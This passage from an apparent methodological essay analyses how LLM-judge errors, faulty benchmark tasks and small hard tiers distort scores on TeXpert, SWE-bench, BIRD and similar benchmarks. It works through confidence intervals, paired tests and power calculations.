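A judge raises a false alarm when it marks something correct as wrong. For example, `\cellcolor`, which colours a table cell, comes from the colortbl package. Loading xcolor with its `table` option also loads colortbl, so a judge that looks only for colortbl by name would wrongly report a missing package.

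Suppose the judge wrongly faults each correct command with probability *f*, independently of the others. A perfect output with *n* commands then passes with probability

$$(1 - f)^n$$

This is compounding again, but in the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. With *f* = 1%, a perfect model would get these scores at roughly TeXpert's average command counts:

| Tier | Commands | Perfect outputs that pass | A true 20-point gap appears as |
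|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 11 | 90% | 18 points |
| Average | 51 | 60% | 12 points |
| Hard | 86 | 42% | 8 points |

The last column follows from a formula that covers both kinds of grading error. Let *T* be the true share of correct outputs, *F* the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects, and *M* the share of faulty outputs that it passes. The reported success rate is

$$R = T(1 - F) + (1 - T)M$$

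If the judge treats models A and B alike, subtracting one model's rate from the other's gives

$$R_A - R_B = (1 - F - M)(T_A - T_B)$$

False alarms therefore make a tier look harder and narrow the gap between models. If the judge faults one model's style more often than the other's, *F* differs between them and the gap can widen or narrow.

Model judges can reject correct work. According to an audit in *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders for AI agents' tasks, the model that judges the MCP-Atlas benchmark rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks and changed its verdict on identical input in 72.

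### Missed errors

A judge that overlooks errors instead makes a tier look easier than it is. If it never raises false alarms, the formula becomes *R* = *T* + (1 − *T*)*M*. If it also passes half of all faulty outputs (*M* = 0.5), a true success rate of 80% appears as 90%, and a true rate of 15% appears as 57.5%. The inflation is larger in the hard tier because more of the outputs there are faulty.

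Harada and colleagues measured this on ManyIFEval, their writing benchmark, by comparing a GPT-4o judge with programs that check each instruction. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Instructions | All met, according to programs | All met, according to GPT-4o | Faulty outputs that GPT-4o passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% | at least 57% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% | at least 56% |

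As a judge, GPT-4o overstated the success rate by 24 percentage points with five instructions and by 44 with ten, even though it passed about the same share of faulty outputs in both cases, assuming it rejected few correct ones. From five instructions to ten, the success rate fell by 36 points when programs checked the outputs, but by only 16 when GPT-4o did.

This leniency may not carry over to LaTeX. Several of the instructions require a specific number of words, sentences or letters, which a program counts exactly but a language model often miscounts. The programs' figures also match GPT-4o's own scores on the benchmark, so GPT-4o was probably grading its own writing.

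AI judges can also be too lenient when grading doesn't involve counting. In *QEDBench*, a test of AI graders on university-level mathematical proofs, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the solutions, while human experts passed 67.7%. The worst failures were in fields such as combinatorics and graph theory, so a judge's accuracy can vary with the subject as well as the length of the answer.

### Which way TeXpert's judge errs

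TeXpert's published scores put some limits on the errors of its judge, GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Codestral produced a total of 120 Hard outputs, and GPT-4o passed none. If all 120 were faulty and GPT-4o passed 5% of faulty outputs, it would have passed about six on average, with only a 0.2% chance of passing none. GPT-4o was therefore not a lenient judge on the Hard tier, perhaps because of the reference solutions.

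The grader may have been more lenient on the Average tier, where it had no references. The lowest score there was 33.3%, so up to about a third of faulty outputs could have passed. Lenient grading on the Average tier and strict grading on the Hard tier would exaggerate the drop in scores between the two tiers.

The scores also limit how often GPT-4o, the judge, could have raised false alarms by rejecting correct outputs. Mistral Large passed 59.3% of the Average requests, so even if all its outputs were correct, GPT-4o rejected at most about 41% of them, a false-alarm rate of about 1% per command. At that rate, a perfect model would still score about 42% on the Hard tier, well above the actual best of 17.5%. False alarms can explain the whole drop only if GPT-4o raised them more often per command on Hard requests.

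Claude's error percentages on the Hard tier are consistent with 82 error labels, 39 of them for unmet requirements. Claude failed all 40 requests, so if the judge listed each error type at most once per output, it reported an unmet requirement in 39 of them. At most one failure could then have rested solely on mistaken complaints about packages or formatting. This reconstruction is not fully reliable, because the same method gives DeepSeek Coder 35 unmet-requirement labels for only 33 failed outputs. Kale and Nadadur could settle the question by checking whether the requirements that the judge marked as unmet were missing from the outputs.

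Some of the errors counted in the Simple tier may be false alarms. The instructions let models return only the part of a document that the request needed. Such a fragment often omits the opening lines, where a LaTeX document loads its packages, and a strict judge could count that as a package error. Package errors made up 18–42% of errors on Simple requests, which need an average of 0.5 packages each, and 12–23% on Hard ones.

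### Faulty tasks gather among the unsolved ones

Even a grader that follows its rules perfectly will reject correct work if the task is faulty. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, studied tests that demand details the task description leaves open. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a date selector that does not crash when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the program to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the description never mentions.

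Such tasks make up a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose a fraction φ of tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, and a model solves a fraction *s* of the rest. The share of its failures that come from faulty tasks is

$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi + (1 - \varphi)(1 - s)}$$

If 10% of tasks are faulty, they account for 18% of the failures of a model that solves half the sound tasks. For a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks, the share is 53%, and at 99% it is 92%. A hard tier made up of tasks that strong models fail can therefore consist mostly of faulty tasks, even when few tasks in the benchmark are faulty.

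An audit's fault rate depends on which tasks the auditors choose. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found tests that enforced one particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks, tests for features missing from the description in 18.8%, and miscellaneous problems in another 5.1%. In total, about 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark if all the unaudited tasks are sound.

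Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read the description and tests for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, without seeing how well any system had done. They flagged a task if both models judged its tests too demanding. They flagged 23% of all tasks, 85% of those that none of the top 30 submissions solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved.

In a check against known cases, this method caught 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too demanding and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. But at least 90% of the top submissions had solved every sound task in the check. The method may wrongly flag sound tasks more often when they are difficult, in which case the 85% figure is too high.

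Aggarwal and Hu therefore also loosened the tests of flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% passed. Looser tests also let some wrong fixes through. When the researchers loosened the tests of tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The 61% is an upper limit on how many of the rejected fixes were correct, but the gap between the two rates suggests that many were.

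The benchmark's successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on models' attempts and failures. A review by AI agents and researchers judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. Any faults in the tasks that the filter cleared would raise these totals. Some faults, such as tests that are too weak, inflate scores instead of lowering them. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem.

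Repairing tasks gives more direct evidence than judging them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many because of faults in the grading scripts. Of 27 tasks they followed up after correcting the instructions, 18 had defeated every system tested before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 of these afterwards. In one case, the tests required an application's name to appear as "Sample", but the original instructions led models to keep "Sample.app". All five systems tested on this task solved it once the instructions mentioned removing the ending.

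Faulty tasks can also create a misleading gap between models, because a model that remembers the original fix from its training data can supply a detail that the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it.

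### Wrong answers in text-to-SQL benchmarks

Many text-to-SQL benchmarks compare the result of a model's query with the result of a query that annotators wrote. If the annotators' query is wrong, a correct answer usually fails. In BIRD, for example, annotators treated "grades 1 through 12" as K-12, which includes kindergarten.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 263 of the 498 distinct tasks in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks whose correct queries are public (62.8%). An AI agent examined every task, whether or not models had failed it. Experts then checked the tasks it flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere.

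These errors change rankings. Jin and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to joint first. Some other systems moved nine places.

Error rates depend on what auditors count as an error. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 68 of 200 random tasks from the same development set (34%), and cites earlier audits of BIRD and Spider with rates from 7% to over 50%. Two doctoral students labelled the tasks independently, and two professors settled their disagreements. The students had agreed on 86% of a larger set of 298 tasks that includes these 200. BIRD's maintainers revised the benchmark in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained.

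BIRD's errors do not seem heavily concentrated in its hardest tier. Zhou and colleagues list 166 errors by tier but not the number of tasks they checked in each, so the table compares their figures with each tier's share of Jin and colleagues' random sample.

| BIRD tier | Share of 166 errors | Share of 100 random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 62% |
| Moderate | 35% | 28% |
| Challenging | 11% | 10% |

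The comparison is rough, partly because many of the 166 errors came from tasks that BIRD's maintainers had already corrected. Still, it suggests that faulty tasks are heavily concentrated among the tasks that models fail, but much less so in a tier that designers labelled hard.

TeXpert also based its tiers on the requests, so faulty tasks may be no more common in its Hard tier than in the others. Its handwritten reference solutions suggest that the Hard requests can be satisfied, but a request can still be ambiguous. The "custom bibliography" in the sample Hard request could mean a custom citation style or a list of entries typed by hand, and a judge might accept only one.

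### Measuring and reducing the bias

Grading errors can differ in size and direction between tiers, so designers need to measure them in each tier. TeXpert's reference solutions are an easy place to start. If the judge grades them without seeing a reference, every rejection is a grading error. Designers can then remove a package or a table row from each solution and count how often the judge detects the omission. They would need similar solutions for the other two tiers. Dan and colleagues ran a comparable check on their revised benchmark and confirmed that every original fix passed and every empty answer failed.

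Known solutions may be tidier than what models write, so people should also grade a random sample of real outputs from each tier. Nine models produced only 360 Hard outputs, few enough to grade completely. With estimates of *F* and *M* for a tier, rearranging the earlier formula gives the true success rate:

$$T = \frac{R - M}{1 - F - M}$$

If the judge passed 2% of faulty Hard outputs and rejected 20% of correct ones, the reported 17.5% pass rate would mean a true rate of about 20%. If it instead rejected half of the correct ones, the true rate would be about 32%.

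Compiling the code leaves the judge with less to check. A script would first have to complete any fragments and supply placeholder images, such as one for the signature in the sample Hard request. LaTeX then reliably detects missing braces and undefined commands in code of any length. But a table with two rows instead of the requested three compiles without an error, and a reference to a missing label usually produces only a warning and question marks on the page.

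Programs can check many of these requirements too, for example by counting a table's rows or reading the first page's footer. Checking the finished document is safer than checking the code, because several packages can produce the same footer. Programs also grade some work incorrectly. The *Veritas* audit found that the tests for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted corrupted output.

Scoring each constraint separately reduces the effect of the judge's remaining mistakes. If a judge wrongly faults 1% of the constraints that an output meets, a perfect output averages 99% on the per-constraint score, whether it has two constraints or fifty. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it would pass 98% of the time with two constraints and 61% with fifty. Separate verdicts also make it easier to see which constraints the judge gets wrong.

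Audits need the same care across tiers. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 programming tasks. The auditing models never saw how often systems solved a task, which kept them from looking harder for faults in the tasks that models fail. The audit counted a test as too strict only after the test had rejected an actual alternative fix.

Finally, every tier should follow the same grading protocol. For TeXpert, this would mean giving the judge a reference solution for every request or for none, and having both judges grade all nine models. *LaTeXBench*, a smaller LaTeX benchmark, comes closer to this. An LLM judge scores all 150 of its items and returns each verdict in a fixed format. Fifty items test each of three skills: writing a document with a required structure, making only the requested edits, and finding a single error planted in LaTeX code.

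The planted errors have known answers, so researchers could also use them to measure how often a judge misses faults. In the editing items, a program can check whether the rest of the document stayed the same by comparing the two files character by character, so this check doesn't need a judge. *LaTeXBench* also reports margins of error for its small samples. These account for chance in which items were included, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient would shift the scores without widening the margins.

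## What a hard tier of 40 tasks can show

Even with a perfect grader, luck would affect a benchmark score, because a model might do better or worse on another set of similar tasks. Luck matters more when a tier has fewer tasks. TeXpert's Hard tier has only 40, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

### TeXpert's scores as task counts

Kale and Nadadur report percentages, but multiplying them by the tier sizes gives the number of tasks each model passed.

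| Model | Simple (250) | Average (150) | Hard (40) | Overall (440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 197 (78.8%) | 88 (58.7%) | 6 (15%) | 291 (66.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 178 (71.2%) | 88 (58.7%) | 4 (10%) | 270 (61.4%) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 173 (69.2%) | 87 (58.0%) | 7 (17.5%) | 267 (60.7%) |
| Mistral Large | 161 (64.4%) | 89 (59.3%) | 4 (10%) | 254 (57.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 (62.8%) | 85 (56.7%) | 0 | 242 (55.0%) |
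| Grok 2 | 156 (62.4%) | 78 (52.0%) | 2 (5%) | 236 (53.6%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 156 (62.4%) | 68 (45.3%) | 2 (5%) | 226 (51.4%) |
| Codestral | 152 (60.8%) | 62 (41.3%) | 0 | 214 (48.6%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 134 (53.6%) | 50 (33.3%) | 0 | 184 (41.8%) |

DeepSeek Coder came first on the Hard tier by a single task, which is weak evidence that it is the better model. If two models both had a true success rate of 16%, their scores on 40 independent tasks would still differ by at least one task about 88% of the time, and by three or more about 44% of the time.

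The drop in scores from the Average tier to the Hard tier is much better established. The smallest drop was 33 points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Gemini had been equally likely to pass a task from either tier, the chance of all 50 of its passes coming from the Average tier would have been less than one in a million.

### How far a score can be from the true rate

A model's true rate on the Hard tier is the share it would pass of a very large set of similar requests, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed none of the 40 tasks, but its true rate could be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of failing all 40 is

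$$(1-p)^{40}$$

A model with a true pass rate of 5% has about a 13% chance of scoring zero on 40 tasks. That chance drops to 2.5% at a true rate of 8.8%. A 95% interval conventionally allows 2.5% at each end, so a score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with any true rate up to about 9%.

The most common formula for a 95% interval gives a different answer. With an observed rate of *p̂* on *n* tasks, it is

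$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language-model benchmarks. The approach relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. On 40 tasks, it can fail badly. Claude's score of zero gets an interval of zero width, which would mean Claude could never pass a Hard request. Grok 2's two passes get an interval of −2% to 12%.

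Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 tasks and known true rates. Even with 100 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning, also uses:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

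For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Applied to the Hard tier, the formula gives these results:

| Models | Passed | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 7 | 17.5% | 9–32% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 15% | 7–29% |
| DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large | 4 | 10% | 4–23% |
| Grok 2, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Codestral | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |

The margins of error in *LaTeXBench* are also Wilson intervals. With 50 items for each skill, a score of 50% has a margin of about 13 points either way.

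These intervals account only for chance in the choice of tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that standard intervals leave out variation from the wording of the prompt, the model's temperature and the choice of judge. Adding tasks makes this problem worse, because the interval gets narrower while the variation it leaves out stays the same. Kale and Nadadur used one prompt template and one judge per model, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

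### Comparing two models on the same tasks

All nine models attempted the same 40 tasks, which allows a better comparison than checking whether two intervals overlap. The usual method is McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes its exact version:

1. Count the tasks that only model A passed (*b*) and those that only model B passed (*c*).
2. Ignore the tasks that both passed or both failed, since they don't favour either model.
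3. Calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as *b* to *c* would be if each disagreement were a fair coin toss.

The result is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

For DeepSeek Coder and Claude, the published totals are enough to run the test. Claude passed nothing, so the two models disagreed on exactly seven tasks, and DeepSeek Coder won them all:

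$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.016$$

The factor of 2 accounts for a 7–0 split in Claude's favour, which would have been just as surprising. The common formula would have given about 0.004 for the same result, making the evidence look much stronger.

When both models passed at least one task, the p-value usually depends on which tasks they passed. Grok 2 passed two Hard tasks, and DeepSeek Coder may have passed both, one or neither of them.

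| Tasks that both passed | Only DeepSeek Coder | Only Grok 2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |

Kale and Nadadur write that DeepSeek Coder "greatly outperforms" both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 on the Hard tier. Its lead over Claude has some support, but its lead over Grok 2 isn't significant in any of the three cases. Its one-task lead over GPT-4o has a p-value of 1 no matter how many tasks both models passed.

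Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods, which give the probability that one model is better than another. If every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, and the models' results are treated as independent, the probability that DeepSeek Coder has a higher true rate is about 61% against GPT-4o and 99.7% against Claude.

Whether an overall lead is significant can also depend on the results for each task. GPT-4o passed 24 more tasks than DeepSeek Coder across the whole benchmark. If 100 tasks were passed by only one of the two models, the split was 62 to 38, with a p-value of 0.02. If there were 200 such tasks, the same totals would mean a split of 112 to 88, with a p-value of 0.10. Kale and Nadadur say they have released their model evaluations, so other researchers could count these tasks.

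Miller explains the advantage of pairing with the variance of the gap, which measures how much the gap would change from one set of tasks to another:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance in the last term is positive when both models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Subtracting it removes the chance variation their scores share. If a tier happens to contain several unusually easy requests, both scores rise, but the gap between them barely changes.

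### Allowing for 36 comparisons

Nine models form 36 pairs. Testing every pair at the 0.05 level could produce at least one false positive even if none of the models differed. The gap between DeepSeek Coder and Claude is also among the largest, so singling out that pair after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence that the two models differ.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This raises 0.016 to 0.56, far above 0.05. With 36 comparisons, a difference between two models would remain significant only if one passed every task the other passed and at least 11 more.

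The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences called significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used it to compare language models in pairs. Most differences remained significant, but not those between models with nearly equal scores. On TeXpert's Hard tier, no difference between models would remain significant with this correction, because the smallest adjusted p-value would be about 0.19 even if the tasks the models passed overlapped in the way that gives the lowest p-values.

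A single test of all nine models gives stronger evidence of a difference. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to more than two models and checks whether they could all have the same true pass rate. With TeXpert's totals, the statistic is at least 20 whichever tasks each model passed, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less. So the models probably differ on Hard requests, or at least their judged scores do, since two judges graded them. The tier is too small to show reliably which models differ.

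### How many tasks would be enough

Kale and Nadadur acknowledge that having only 40 Hard tasks may limit how far their findings generalise, and they encourage others to add more Hard tasks and make them more complex. Adding tasks would narrow the intervals, but making them more complex would have made the 2024 models even harder to tell apart, because three of the nine already scored zero.

A power calculation estimates how many tasks a comparison needs. Power is the chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose two models have true rates of 17.5% and 10%, the observed scores of DeepSeek Coder and DeepSeek V3. If each model gets its own independent sample of tasks, the number needed per model is

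$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.175 \times 0.825 + 0.10 \times 0.90\,]}{(0.175 - 0.10)^2} \approx 330$$

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about eight times the size of TeXpert's Hard tier.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce this number. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test would detect with 80% power. If the models disagree on a fraction *d* of the tasks, it is approximately

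$$\text{smallest detectable gap} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Solving for *n* gives the number of tasks needed to detect the same 7.5-point gap:

| Share of tasks on which the models disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 7.5% (the stronger model passes everything the weaker one does) | 105 |
| 15% | 210 |
| 24% (the models' successes are unrelated) | 335 |

With 40 tasks, the exact test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if one model passes at least six more tasks than the other, an observed gap of 15 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be nearly 20 points even in the best case, where the weaker model passes no task that the stronger one fails. If one model passes and the other fails on 30% of the tasks, the true gap has to be about 25 points.

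*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses similar calculations to decide which results to rank. It has about 26 test items per language. At a stricter significance level of 0.01, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points for the difference to be significant, but their scores can differ by at most 25 points. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language.

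A non-significant result on a small tier is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. The audit of video methods makes this point about a comparison with 200 items, five times as many as TeXpert's Hard tier.

Running each task several times also helps, up to a point. Miller divides the variation in scores into differences between tasks and luck within each task, and repeated attempts reduce only the luck. Suppose each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formula, the smallest detectable gap on 40 tasks is then about 29 points with one attempt per task and about 15 points with ten. TeXpert's Hard tasks were much harder than this for the models tested, so the exact figures do not apply to them.

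Kale and Nadadur set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time, so repeating their tests would add little. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce random variation. At zero, a model always gives the answer to a true-or-false question that it would otherwise give most often, whether right or wrong, so scores vary less between runs but more between tasks.

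### Is there a threshold between Average and Hard?

Kale and Nadadur take the steep fall on Hard requests as evidence of a threshold, but it could also come from errors compounding across commands, even if a model's skill at each command stays the same.

Suppose an answer passes only if all of its *n* commands are right, and each fails with the same independent probability *f*. By the compounding formula, the score is *S* = (1 − *f*)^*n*, so

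$$f = 1 - S^{1/n}$$

The table shows this calculation for GPT-4o, using the average number of commands in each tier. The last column gives the results for both ends of the score's 95% Wilson interval.

| Tier | Score | Average commands | Implied failure rate per command | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 78.8% | 10.9 | 2.2% | 1.7–2.8% |
| Average | 58.7% | 51.2 | 1.0% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Hard | 15% | 85.9 | 2.2% | 1.4–3.0% |

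GPT-4o's score fell by 64 points from Simple to Hard, but its implied failure rate per command was 2.2% in both tiers. At that rate, it would have scored about 33% in the Average tier, but it scored 59%. The other five models that passed any Hard tasks also had a dip in implied failure rate in the Average tier, and their rates were lower on Hard requests than on Simple ones.

This does not rule out a threshold. Some failures have little to do with the number of commands, such as misreading the request or leaving out the packages in a short fragment. These failures would raise the implied rate per command most in the Simple tier, where there are few commands to spread them over. The formula can allow for them with a constant *c*, the chance of avoiding all such failures:

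$$S = c\,(1-f)^n$$

If *c* is the same in two tiers, dividing one score by the other cancels it and leaves the failure rate for each extra command. For GPT-4o, this rate is 0.7% between Simple and Average and 3.9% between Average and Hard. This fivefold increase looks much more like the threshold that Kale and Nadadur describe.

Both calculations use the same three scores, and the opposite conclusions come from different assumptions about *c*. They also share several weaknesses:

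- Commands differ in difficulty, and Hard requests may need rarer ones. The failure rate could then rise even if the number of commands had no effect.
- Failures on different commands are not independent. One missing package can break many commands at once.
- The averages hide a wide spread within each tier. Using the reported standard deviations and assuming a bell curve changes the first set of rates to about 2.3%, 1.1% and 2.5%, so this weakness matters less.
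- Only the Hard tier's judge had reference solutions, so stricter grading could account for part of the fall.

Plotting pass or fail against the number of commands in each request would be a better test. A threshold would appear as a sudden drop at roughly the same number of commands in both tiers, while compounding would produce a smooth decline.

### How tier sizes set the overall score

TeXpert's overall score counts every task equally, so the largest tier has the most influence. Simple tasks make up 57% of the total, Average tasks 34% and Hard tasks 9%. A model that failed every Hard task could still score 91% overall.

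Giving each tier equal weight swaps second and third place:

| Model | Every task equal | Every tier equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.4% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 60.7% | 48.2% |
| Mistral Large | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0% | 39.8% |
| Grok 2 | 53.6% | 39.8% |

DeepSeek V3 passed five more Simple tasks and one more Average task than DeepSeek Coder, but three fewer Hard tasks. If the Hard tier had 80 tasks instead of 40 and both models kept the same success rates, they would tie overall. Their overall ranking therefore depends on how many tasks Kale and Nadadur wrote for each tier.

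Equal weighting also makes the overall score more sensitive to luck on the Hard tier, because one Hard task then counts as much as 6.25 Simple tasks. For DeepSeek Coder, the Hard tier's share of the variance in the overall score would rise from 6% to 59%. A user who mostly needs short snippets might prefer the original weights, while one who writes full papers would care more about the Hard tier. Reporting the three tiers separately lets readers choose their own weights.

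### Few successes at PROBE's hardest level

The same problem can affect a much larger benchmark. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages, with five attempts at each. They sorted the problems by the length and complexity of human solutions in Python. A clustering algorithm first produced five groups, but the hardest had only seven problems. They considered that too few for meaningful statistics, so they merged this group with the next hardest, leaving 74 problems at the top level.

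| Model | Level 0 (796 problems) | Level 1 (520) | Level 2 (261) | Level 3 (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 51% | 31% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 31% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 51% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 46% | 14% | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44% | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 39% | 9% | 2% | 3% |

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the complexity of the models' correct programs with that of human solutions. A score of zero meant equal complexity, and a positive score meant the model's program was simpler. The average across models was 0.21 to 0.24 on the first three levels and 0.66 on the hardest.

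They warn against relying on this jump, because most models solved only a handful of the hardest problems. GPT-4.1-mini, which solved the most, scored 0.38, much closer to its results on easier levels. Even in a tier of 74 problems, an average over solved problems can come from very few programs.

Nogueira and colleagues are less cautious about the success rates. Qwen2.5 14B beat the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B by 5 points on the easiest level but trailed it by 1 point on the hardest, where it scored 2% and the Coder model scored 3%. They suggest that specialised training in programming helps more on complex tasks. A 1-point difference on 74 problems is weak evidence for this, though it may be true.

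Running each problem in several programming languages, as *PerfArena* does, adds attempts but no new problems. A model that misunderstands a problem in Python will probably misunderstand it in Java too. Miller found a similar effect on MGSM, a set of maths questions translated into several languages. Accounting for the correlation between translations of the same question almost doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

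### The case for small hard tiers

Small hard tiers can be a reasonable compromise, because good hard tasks take a lot of money or labor to produce. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts estimated to have cost about $2 million. FrontierMath needed more than 60 mathematicians to write around 300 problems. Kale and Nadadur wrote and checked a LaTeX solution for each Hard request by hand, and doing this for 330 requests would have taken much longer. Forty carefully checked tasks may be more informative than 330 tasks with many faults, since a larger sample does not correct a biased grader.

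Forty tasks are enough to show major progress between generations of models, but not to rank models of similar ability. If a newer model passed 32 of TeXpert's 40 Hard tasks, its lead over DeepSeek Coder would be significant after Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons, whichever tasks each model had passed. Even in the least favourable case, in which the two models passed none of the same tasks, the corrected p-value would be about 0.003.

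*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, supports choosing the number of tasks with a particular comparison in mind. It advises evaluators to use power analysis and to balance statistical power against cost, and warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard do not help to compare models. TeXpert's Hard tier was nearly too hard for the models of 2024, which together passed only 25 of 360 attempts.

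Under the assumptions in Miller's worked example, a new benchmark needs about 730 questions to detect a 3-point gap. The example gives about 1,000 because of an arithmetic error. Few hard tiers could reach even 730 questions, so their designers usually have to settle for detecting larger gaps.

Publishing each model's result on every task takes almost no effort and makes a small tier more useful. Readers can then run paired tests, try other weightings and combine the results with new tasks. The Python library *evalci* (2026), for example, can compute confidence intervals from a table of these results and compare models, correcting for the number of models.

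## Hard subsets chosen by human ratings or model failures, and whether their results carry over

Benchmark designers can fill a hard tier by counting commands or constraints, by asking people how difficult each task is, or by keeping the tasks that models fail. The choice affects which models do well on the tier and how far the results apply to other tasks.

### Contestants' votes and submissions

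*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 232 programming contest problems, 159 from China's National Olympiad in Informatics (NOI) and 73 from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams.

The NOI labels come from a practice website where contestants vote on each problem's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 7. Problems rated 2–3 are easy, 4–5 medium and 6–7 hard. Only contestants who have solved a problem can vote on it, so the ratings leave out everyone who failed to solve it.

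The ICPC has no such ratings, so Wang and colleagues calculated a score from contest records:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accepted submissions}}{\text{all submissions}} \times \frac{\text{teams that tried the problem}}{\text{all teams}}$$

A problem is rated easy if it scores 0.4 or more and hard if it scores 0.1 or less. Suppose 50 of 100 teams try a problem and submit 120 programs, of which 30 are correct. The score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the problem is medium. If only 35 teams had tried it, with the same share of correct programs, the score would be 0.0875 and the problem would be hard. Teams tend to skip problems that look difficult, but they also run out of time, so the score partly reflects how the contest went.

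The two methods put 117 problems, half the benchmark, in the hard tier. The table shows how often four models solved the problems in Python on a single attempt.

| Model | Easy (36) | Medium (79) | Hard (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 61.7% | 9.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.3% | 51.3% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.5% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 5.9% | 0.3% |

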